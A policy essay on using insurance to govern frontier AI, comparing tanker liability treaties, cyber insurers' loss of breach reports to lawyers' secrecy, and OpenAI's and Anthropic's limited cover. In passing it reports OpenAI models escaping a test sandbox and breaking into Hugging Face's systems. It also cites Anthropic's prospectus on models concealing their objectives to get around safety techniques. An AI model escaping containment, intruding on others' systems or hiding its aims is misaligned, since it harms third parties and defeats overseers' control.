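When nearly every ship needs cover from the same few insurers, whoever controls those insurers has great power. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Insurance Post's *Global tanker fleet hit by EU oil sanctions* reported that the measures affected around 95% of the world's tankers, because the clubs that insured them followed European rules. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS,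 tankers needed cover to unload at nearly all major terminals, so they stopped taking Iranian cargo and Iran's exports plummeted.

Europe had also banned imports of Iranian oil, and the United States was putting pressure on Iran's banks, so insurance was not the only cause. But the Japanese government thought the loss of cover serious enough to offer its own guarantee, so that Japanese tankers could keep carrying some of the oil.

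A tanker without club cover can rely on such a guarantee, or it can trade without credible insurance. Sanctions since 2022 have stopped many clubs from covering ships that carry Russian crude, and a "shadow fleet" of 600 to 1,100 vessels has emerged, according to the IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026). Many are old ships with unclear owners and poor insurance, and some fly flags they have no right to. The IMO's list of falsely flagged vessels had about 520 entries in April 2026. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) puts the number at 587 in December.

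The *Caroline Bezengi* left Russia in May 2026 with about 800,000 barrels of crude for India. An explosion disabled the tanker on 8 June, and three weeks later it hit rocks off Oman. A Fortune commentary, which FleetLeaks republished as *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026), describes how each party that should have paid was missing. The registered owner, a Marshall Islands company, had dissolved in February. The ship's claimed registry was Cameroon, which had suspended its international register after finding two fraudulent websites issuing its flag. Nobody has publicly identified an insurer. By one estimate, the clean-up would cost $200–500 million, which is more than the treaty would require even the largest tanker to insure.

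Oman belongs to the compensation fund as well as the liability treaty, but a spokesperson for the fund said it would not pay because it was treating the explosion as an act of war. If Oman sued, the fund would have to prove that the explosion was one.

Oman had little chance to prevent any of this, because the treaty requires checks in ports and the ship was only passing. Russia, where the ship loaded, was supposed to check its insurance but had an obvious interest in letting the oil leave. Norway has tried to fill this gap by asking foreign tankers in its waters to send in their insurance certificates, as the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Measures against the shadow fleet* explains. Answering is voluntary, so the ships that respond will presumably be mostly those with valid insurance.

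Using insurance to enforce sanctions has therefore weakened insurance as a safety tool. The sanctions put pressure on Iran and Russia, but they also gave many shipowners a reason to operate without the clubs' insurance, and those owners avoided the clubs' inspections as well as the sanctions.

### What an international AI body could copy

Two published proposals borrow from shipping. Afroze would require companies that sell or heavily use autonomous AI systems in finance, hiring and healthcare to join mutual pools modelled on the clubs. A victim would claim from the pool without proving fault. The pool would recover the money from any member that had broken its rules or concealed a known flaw, much as a club can pursue a dishonest shipowner. Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, share larger ones with the other pools, and reinsure losses above $500 million. The scheme would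 suit frequent, moderate harms better than a disaster caused by one widely used model, because such a disaster could hit all the pools at once.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for their oversight of AI. Member countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The proposal is modelled partly on the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

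The tanker treaty suggests how a certificate of insurance for AI developers might work, though neither proposal is built around one. A developer's home government would certify that an insurer covers the developer up to a stated sum. Other governments would accept the certificate and bar developers without one from their data centres, app stores and public contracts. The duty to insure could begin at a certain amount of computing power used in training, as the tanker owner's begins at 2,000 tons of oil.

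A certificate like the one tankers carry would show that an AI developer had an insurer, but not what the insurer had found. A government that wanted honest information about a model would need the certificate to include details such as which tests the insurer had seen, who had signed for them and when. The boiler inspectors' form is a better guide for this than the tanker certificate.

Governments should also agree on which insurers are acceptable before they promise to honour each other's certificates. The tanker states promised first and are still arguing about which insurers to accept. An official should be able to confirm a policy with the insurer's regulator, since a website proved worthless in the case of the *Amnah*.

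Some of the treaty's terms would be dangerous to copy. A tanker owner is not liable if an act of war caused the damage, or if a third party caused all of it on purpose. These events are rare for tankers, but a terrorist or hostile state misusing a model is one of the main ways an AI catastrophe might happen, and a developer would argue that the attacker alone was to blame. The liability limits are also slow to change. States must wait at least five years between increases, and each increase takes another three years to take effect after adoption. A frontier developer can train several generations of models in that time.

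The port check is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. A tanker has to enter a harbour to deliver its oil, and an official there can ask for its insurance certificate. When a developer sells access to its model through large cloud companies, governments also have a few places where they can check. But a certificate would do little to control a model once its developer had published its weights (the numbers that make it work), and a victim might have as much trouble finding someone to sue as Oman has had.

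## Cyber insurance: why two decades of questionnaires taught insurers little

A company's computer network is harder to survey than a ship's hull, because it may contain thousands of machines, its staff keep changing it, and an intruder may need only one forgotten account to get in. Cyber insurers have mostly relied on questionnaires that customers fill in themselves. Their experience is probably the nearest precedent for insuring AI developers, whose software also changes quickly and faces deliberate attacks.

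### From data breaches to ransomware

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. People who learned of a theft could sue, and insurers began to cover the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 survey in which legal expenses averaged $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $990,000 for detection and investigation and $170,000 for notifying people. Limiting the cost of lawsuits was therefore an early priority for cyber insurers.

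In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market, believing that insurers would spread good security much as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. It expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them, and revise their terms every year, while a regulator might need years to pass a single rule.

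Applicants for cyber cover now answer dozens of questions about encryption, software updates and plans for responding to an attack. A truthful yes can still mislead the insurer, because a company may encrypt its data badly or use multi-factor authentication everywhere except on a few old accounts. Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, report that most insurers set the premium by the customer's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore pay the same as before.

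Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected the rise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also changed what they asked customers for, but did not always base the changes on data. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) quotes one underwriter as saying that the company's new approach to ransomware came from the underwriter's own understanding "and not from real data".

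Insurers have since become stricter. Trout reports that they now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack). They also scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form, sometimes with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* partly credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard.

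Scans reduce the problem of false answers, because an insurer that can see an unpatched server doesn't have to ask about it. They work less well for questions such as whether staff would notice an intruder at night, and a scan from outside covers only the parts of a network that face the internet.

### Which answers predict a claim

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that many cyber insurers require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication but often lack good evidence about which of these works best. Even an insurer's own claims files may not show which safeguards a customer had in place when it was attacked.

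Suppose that multi-factor authentication, properly installed, cuts a firm's yearly chance of a claim from 4% to 1%. Of 1,000 firms that tell the insurer they use it, 600 have installed it properly, and the other 400 have left gaps that make it useless. The insurer can expect 6 claims from the first group and 16 from the second, an overall claim rate of 2.2%. The control therefore seems to prevent 45% of claims when it actually prevents 75%, and the insurer can't tell which firms deserve the larger discount.

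To correct the figure, the insurer needs to learn after each claim whether the control was working on the account the attackers used. The investigators who examine the network can often tell, but their findings rarely reach the insurer in writing.

### Investigations that leave no report

An American company with cyber insurance usually responds to an attack by calling its insurer's hotline, which often connects it to a law firm. The lawyers choose technical investigators and direct their work. In 2018 lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents.

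Companies put lawyers in charge of breach investigations largely to keep the findings secret. In a lawsuit, each side can normally demand the other's relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to get legal advice, and it can extend to consultants who help the lawyer give that advice. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither is certain to cover an investigator's report, because a company also has ordinary business reasons to find out how the attackers got in.

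A company may have to give its report on a data breach to the people suing it, even if its lawyers directed the investigation. Capital One hired a law firm the day after it discovered a 2019 theft of data on 100 million customers. The bank and the firm engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction, and Mandiant reported on what had failed and how to fix it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing. The bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if no lawsuit had been likely. It had also shared the report with technical staff and managers, and its contract with Mandiant predated the breach.

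Many lawyers concluded that it was safer not to have a written report. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 breach lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because in such a report "we would have to document all the screw ...".

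When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers are especially wary of written recommendations, because if the client makes only three of nine recommended improvements, the other six become evidence of negligence after the next attack.

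The remaining reports are also a biased sample. Several lawyers said they were less likely to ask for a report if the client's security was very poor, and more likely to if the attackers had got past good defences. An insurer that studied only these reports might conclude that good defences often fail.

### What insurers hear instead

Insurers usually get a phone call in which a lawyer answers factual questions. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. One insurer compared the process to a game of telephone, because the findings pass through several people and arrive garbled. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study based on the same interviews, reports that one of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in less than 5% of claims.

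The lawyers' usual explanation is that showing a document to the insurer might make it available to people suing the company. The law lets parties with a common legal interest share privileged material, but when Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had directly decided whether this covers cyber insurers. Some lawyers also said that the insurer might use the document to refuse the claim or raise the premium.

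One insurer tried holding its discussions after paying the claim, when the customer no longer had to fear a refusal. Customers and their lawyers often still said little, even though the insurer sometimes declined to renew the policy as a result. A foreign insurer had more success by refusing to pay until it saw the report. Another had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over all such reports, but it was not yet pressing customers to accept it.

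Insurers helped create this arrangement, since they choose the law firms. Each insurer keeps a list of firms whose fees it will pay. Woods and colleagues examined the lists of 24 insurers and found that four law firms, 6% of those listed, held 38% of the places. Investigators depend on these law firms for work, and one investigator said that he and his peers fear the lawyers much more than they fear the client.

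### Why a liability insurer may prefer silence

Cyber insurers pay for lawsuits as well as for cleaning up after an attack, so a document that helps victims win in court costs the insurer money. The same is true of any liability insurer. Its expected payout is the chance of harm, times the size of the harm, times the chance that victims can prove their case. Safer conduct reduces the payout by making harm less likely, but concealment can also reduce it by making the case harder to prove, without reducing the harm.

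Suppose an AI developer has a 5% yearly chance of doing $100 million of harm, and victims who must prove carelessness would succeed 60% of the time. A safety measure costing $800,000 a year would cut the chance of harm to 4%. Lawyers charging $200,000 a year could keep enough out of written records to halve the victims' chance of success.

| What the insurer pays for | Expected harm per year | Expected payout if victims must prove carelessness | Expected payout if they need not |
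|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| The safety measure | $4 million | $2.4 million | $4 million |
| The lawyers | $5 million | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Both | $4 million | $1.2 million | $4 million |

The safety measure prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs society. But it saves the insurer only $600,000, so the insurer would not pay for it. The lawyers save the insurer $1.5 million. After their work, the safety measure saves the insurer only another $300,000, so concealment also makes safety a worse investment.

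An insurer that covers only what an AI developer owes to other people might care even less about learning than cyber insurers do. A cyber insurer also pays its own customer's losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a network after ransomware, and secrecy does not reduce those losses. Cyber insurers tolerate secrecy anyway, partly for fear of losing customers. A pure liability insurer would have one less reason to object to it.

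### How strong the evidence is

The interviews show how lawyers and investigators work, but they can't establish how common each practice is across the country or that missing reports led to more attacks. Woods and colleagues were not confident that their interviewees could judge such effects, and most of the lawyers denied that spoken advice was less likely to be followed. The sample's coverage was strong, with people from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers.

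The most relevant finding for AI may be a more reassuring one about the security tests that companies run before any attack. The law rarely keeps the results of these tests from people who later sue, but most interviewees thought companies ran them anyway because better security was worth more than the legal risk. Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that secrecy distorted this testing.

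A developer's safety tests are more like these routine checks than like a breach investigation. The developer runs many of them for its own engineering reasons, so the prospect of lawsuits probably would not stop them, but it could change how the results are written up. Some lawyers tone down security assessments or remove "high-risk" warnings, and one told testers to leave a terrible assessment as a draft. An AI insurer that asked only for final reports would not see such a draft.

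### Why AI insurers might repeat the pattern

Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability insurers to do little to make AI developers safer. Their first reason is that insurers lack data. Many AI incidents don't have to be reported, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about them. Even the victim may not know that AI was involved, for example when a hacker uses a model to write malicious software. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could learn to price coverage for self-driving cars, because car crashes are visible and frequent.

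The data that insurers do collect goes out of date because attackers adapt to new defences and AI models change. An insurer could make up for poor records by examining each customer closely, but few insurers employ people who could do this for an AI system, and brokers and clients push for light checks. In cyber insurance, many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting their clients.

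Insurers would also have to know which safeguards to ask for, but there is little agreement on this beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. No single insurer has much reason to pay for research on the question, because its rivals could copy the resulting safeguards from its application form.

A fault in Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit many of a cyber insurer's customers at once. Many insurers therefore exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and limit how much cover they sell. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to treat AI the same way, because so many businesses rely on a few AI models. When a policy excludes a disaster, its premium doesn't reflect the risk of that disaster, however carefully the insurer calculates it.

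In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already argued more broadly that most of what insurers do to make customers careful only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Suppose a firm's accidents cost $10 million a year without insurance. Once insured, the firm grows careless and the figure rises to $14 million, until the insurer's inspections bring it down to $11 million. The insurer has prevented $3 million of losses, but the public is still $1 million worse off than if the firm had no insurance. Trout makes the same comparison but expects insurers to bring losses below the uninsured level more often.

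Parts of the argument apply less well to frontier developers than to ordinary businesses. By 2020 at least four million American firms had cyber insurance, and an insurer could hardly send an expert to each. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the premium on a policy large enough to matter would pay for a proper examination. But so few developers will also produce even fewer claims to learn from.

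### Trout's reply

Trout answers that every new risk lacks a record of losses at first, and that AI is in some ways easier to study than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a live model cheaply to see how it fails. He also points out that nuclear insurers did well with very little data. In the 1970s, when the latest government estimate was one serious incident in 20,000 years of reactor operation, insurers estimated about one in 400, which turned out to be roughly right.

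Trout also views cyber insurance more favourably. Insurers keep their loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums) well under control and make a profit. He takes this as a sign that crude measures such as a company's size and sector predict risk fairly well, at least in aggregate.

But an insurer can be right about its customers as a group while knowing very little about any one of them. Suppose it covers 100 firms, of which 50 are careful and cost it $10,000 each a year in claims, and 50 are careless and cost it $30,000 each. If it charges every firm $30,000, it collects $3 million a year and pays out $2 million. That is a healthy loss ratio, even if the insurer can't tell which firms are careful. The nuclear estimate has the same limitation, because it described reactors in general and did not identify the most dangerous one.

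So Trout and his opponents are partly answering different questions, his about the industry as a whole and theirs about the individual developer. A crude premium doesn't reward a developer for lying about safety, unless lying is the only way to get cover, but it also gives the insurer little reason to find out the truth. CSIS takes a similar view of cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let underwriters push policyholders to reduce their risk as well as price it.

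Trout largely agrees with his critics about concealment. He writes that spending on lawyers is sometimes a less risky investment for an insurer than spending on safety, and thinks only a change in the law can fix this. He proposes one such change, strict liability for AI catastrophes, and cites workers' compensation as a precedent. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories were also modernising in those years, so the laws may explain only part of the fall.

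### What a change in the law would fix

The table considers three reforms, each on its own.

| Obstacle | Insurance mandate | Liability without proof of carelessness | A single insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave an insurer that checks closely | Remains | Remains | Mostly removed, unless they can go without cover |
| Rivals copy an insurer's safety research | Remains | Remains | Removed |
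| Insurers have few past losses to study | Remains | Remains | Slightly reduced, because one insurer holds all the records |
| Models and attacks change quickly | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Policies exclude the largest losses | Removed, if the law forbids it and someone will sell the cover | Remains, and could get worse | Reduced, if insurers pool their money |
| Developers hide evidence of carelessness | Remains | Mostly removed | Remains |
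| Developers hide evidence that their model caused the harm | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A mandate alone could make insurers' checks worse. Firms that buy cover only because they must would tend to choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions, much as some shipowners register their ships in countries with lax rules. A mandate also achieves little if developers rarely owe damages. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), commenting on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warns that insurance without liability behind it probably will not make companies bear the costs they cause.

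Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, deals most directly with the secrecy that Schwarcz and colleagues found. In the last column of the earlier table, lawyers who hide carelessness save the insurer nothing, while the safety measure saves it $1 million, more than the measure costs. But victims would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan an attack, the best evidence might be the developer's record of the conversations, so the developer would have a reason not to keep it. Strict liability for businesses could also raise the cost of insurance, and Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this could harm the people such liability is meant to protect.

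If there were only one insurer, it could insist on seeing every test and incident report, because a developer required to insure could not buy cover elsewhere. But the insurer would still save money whenever victims lost in court, so it might learn a great deal about the risks and have a financial reason to keep that information from the public.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege that would keep a company's response to a cyberattack confidential, whether or not lawyers led it. The company could show its findings to an insurer or regulator without losing that protection. In exchange, it would have to disclose specified technical evidence, so victims could use the facts while the company's frank discussions stayed private.

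The payment card industry already has a rule like this. After a theft of card data, the affected company must let a certified investigator establish what happened and send the findings to the industry's standards council. After hackers attacked the retailer Target in 2013, people suing the company could obtain material from that investigation, while a separate investigation for Target's lawyers stayed confidential. An equivalent rule for AI could require developers to preserve test results and usage records automatically, before anyone knows whether they are embarrassing.

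Someone would still have to enforce such a requirement. Many of the breach lawyers said it was not worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission, because they thought it was either too short of staff to prosecute or likely to punish a company however much it cooperated. One lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because clients had to deal with it on other matters. A state insurance regulator that investigated breaches at insurance companies could usually get the information it wanted, because it could threaten to revoke their licences.

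## What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure today

How much an insurer cares about a developer's behaviour depends partly on how much the insurer could lose, and OpenAI's insurers apparently could not lose very much. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Aon, an insurance broker, had arranged up to $300 million of cover for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal, but the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits against it. Authors and The New York Times were suing over copyright, and the parents of a 16-year-old were suing over his suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), or 200 times its reported cover.

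The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. CSIS adds that both have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

### Anthropic's settlement and its prospectus

S&P Global reports that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for pirating half a million books to train its chatbot. That comes to about $3,000 a book. Anthropic was reportedly paying some of this from its own funds, but EconoFact notes that the exact share was unclear. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, confirms that insurance did not cover the whole sum. A shortage of cover may not be the only reason,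 since an insurer could also invoke the usual exclusion for intended harm if Anthropic meant to copy the books, as it arguably did.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The filing contains its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic warns investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It adds that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also thinks insurers may lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses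 Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Companies tend to be gloomy in the risk section of a prospectus, because a warning may protect them if investors later sue. But Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, also says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

The table compares OpenAI's reported cover with other sums. The limits for specialist AI insurers come from CSIS. The figure for Anthropic's cash comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus.

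| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that Armilla, a specialist AI insurance firm, offers one customer | $25 million |
| Most that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers one customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | up to $300 million, disputed |
| Private policy for an American nuclear site | $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Reinsurance that the shipowners' clubs buy for a single claim | up to $3.1 billion |
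| Anthropic's cash on hand | $131 billion |

Very large companies can buy several billion dollars of cover for property, cargo or workers' injuries. So insurers have the money for a policy ten times the size of OpenAI's, but they commit it to risks they have seen many times. Even those policies would cover only a small part of a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions.

### One fault, thousands of claims

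The shipowners' clubs can offer so much cover partly because one tanker running aground does not make others run aground. Insurers of AI can't assume that losses will be independent, because thousands of businesses use the same few models for tasks such as hiring, lending and medical advice. Kalinich told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

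Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 1 in 500. If all 1,000 firms rely on one model and suffer a loss only when it fails, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing every firm at once, a total of $1 billion.

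The insurer therefore needs access to $1 billion instead of about $20 million. If investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, that capital costs $80 million a year instead of $1.6 million. Adding the expected payout brings the total premium to about $90 million instead of about $12 million, although the average loss is the same.

This also limits how much a customer can save by being safer. If the 1,000 firms halved their chance of failure, the expected payout would fall by $5 million, but the insurer would still need the whole $1 billion, so premiums would fall by only about 6%. (An insurer that charges a multiple of its expected payout would give a bigger discount.) Most of the premium would depend on how much the insurer might have to pay out at once, whatever the firms told it about their precautions.

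Insurers have stopped covering correlated losses before. After the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers left the British market for terrorism cover, and the government had to help set up a pool, Pool Re.

Developers' contracts determine whose insurers would pay first. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and others offer comparable terms. If a faulty model cost 1,000 customers $10 million each, and each had paid OpenAI $200,000 in fees over those twelve months, the losses would total $10 billion. OpenAI would owe at most $200 million, which might fit within its reported cover, and the customers and their insurers would bear the other $9.8 billion.

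Developers do promise to protect customers against some intellectual property claims, and Sellers notes that Anthropic has given indemnities with no cap. The limit on fees also does not bind people who never signed the contract. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power to defend the wider community, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. The break-in caused little lasting harm, but the $100 million request alone equals a third of OpenAI's reported cover.

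### Ordinary insurers withdraw

Because so much of the loss falls on customers, their ordinary insurers have begun to protect themselves. Most business policies date from before generative AI and do not mention it, so they probably cover many AI losses that no insurer has priced. Insurers call this silent cover. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits when businesses worry about gaps, but the reinsurance broker Lockton Re had already found in February that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

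The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American regulators in late 2025 to let them exclude AI losses. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a victim's claim that AI was involved could by itself give the insurer a reason not to pay.

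The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, had already drafted exclusions for generative AI, and the one for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April. In July, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

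These figures measure permission to exclude AI, and an insurer with permission may not use it. AIG said it had no current plans to do so. CSIS also cites a table, based on work by Aon, of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are available, 9 are limited and 90 are excluded. This makes the retreat look larger than it is, because a business needs only one policy that covers a given risk. Insurance against discrimination claims by employees would not normally cover a stolen patent, for example, so many of the 90 would be exclusions even in a healthy market. Some AI risks are excluded from all eight kinds, which is more worrying.

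A few specialists, including AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch, are selling explicit cover for AI, as are some established insurers. Trout, who works for AIUC, describes the market as crowded with start-ups. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. In one case, Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool. Underwriters at Beazley now ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI, which an insurer that excludes AI from a policy has no reason to do.

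### Nine conditions of insurability

In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research association, examined why generative AI is hard to insure. The report applied nine conditions for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982.

| Condition | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI | Fails outright? |
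|---|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a large scale | Yes |
| Average loss | Typical claims of a manageable size | False information or a fine can be very costly, and there are few past claims to go by | Yes |
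| Frequency of losses | Enough claims to estimate the chance of another | There is little data now, though enough claims are likely in the medium term | No |
| Equal information | An insurer that knows about as much as its customer | Insurers struggle to check the risks and how firms manage them | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the risk and that customers can pay | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps too far for small firms | No |
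| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased | No |
| Legality | Law that permits the cover and is reasonably settled | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

CSIS first lists the failures as maximum loss, frequency and information, but later replaces frequency with average loss. The later list is right because it matches Jia and colleagues' own summary, and they expect that there will eventually be enough claims to estimate frequency.

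They also call the ratings subjective and open to debate, and the one for average loss is a good example. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares Air Canada, which lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's false answer, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. But an insurer would treat these as separate risks, each with a narrower range of losses.

The assessment mainly concerns businesses that use generative AI. In a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Interest was higher among firms that had already suffered serious AI failures, a possible sign of adverse selection. A frontier developer's maximum loss would presumably be larger than these firms', because a fault in its model could affect all of them at once.

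CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental failure, and argues that fixing it would make the others easier to fix. This seems only partly right. An insurer with full information about a developer would price its cover with more confidence and might offer more of it. But if the developer truthfully reported a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, the insurer would still need $100 billion to cover it. Honest disclosure also would not remove the correlation between losses, so an insurer could still face many claims at once.

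### What small policies do to disclosure

Developers with so little cover stand to gain or lose little money by what they tell insurers. If Anthropic bought $300 million of cover at 5% of the limit, it would pay $15 million a year. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the premium would equal about two hours' revenue. Even if good test results halved that premium, the saving could hardly influence when Anthropic released a model. The threat of rescission would have little effect either, since losing the whole $300 million would cost Anthropic about 0.2% of its cash.

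Anthropic still has a reason to take care, because it pays for uninsured harm itself and could cover an accident that would bankrupt most firms. In Shavell's terms, it is judgment-proof only for enormous harms, at least while it has the cash. But Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so much of that cash may be gone by the time victims sue. And a developer that bears its own losses may want to know how dangerous its models are without wanting to tell anyone else.

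A law that let developers meet an insurance mandate with only a captive, an insurer they own themselves, would add very little scrutiny. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", because the developer moves money from one part of its business to another. The captive's managers answer to the company they are supposed to examine, so they are unlikely to press questions it dislikes. A captive often passes part of its risk to outside reinsurers, who can ask their own questions, but only about the part they agree to take.

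### What the prospectus brought out

Anthropic has disclosed more in public because of securities law than because of its insurers. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks. In them Anthropic warns that its models write a growing share of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend) could undermine that work. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Insurers would want this information, which is now public.

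The law gives Anthropic good reason to include such warnings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a prospectus that contains an important falsehood or misleads by leaving out a fact. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are generally liable for what the company wrote unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The banks, also called underwriters, are therefore outsiders with money at stake who have to question the company, much as an insurer would.

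However, admitting a danger on an insurance application can raise the premium, whereas admitting it in a prospectus protects the company if the danger materialises, though it may put off some buyers. Companies therefore warn investors of many dangers in broad terms. An underwriter who read Anthropic's statement that its models can conceal their objectives would ask which model did so, in which test and how often. The price of cover depends on such details, but a company can often meet its duty to investors without disclosing them.

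The government does not vouch for the prospectus either, and the document carries a notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot, treats most alignment problems as routine and mentions existential risk only briefly. Nolan thinks these may be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Both can be right, because other companies have set a low standard. A prospectus also has to sell shares, and only companies that offer shares to the public need one.

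Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Under the present rules, harm to the public matters to investors mainly when it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for the company. A liability insurer similarly tends to overlook public harm that doesn't lead to claims against the company.

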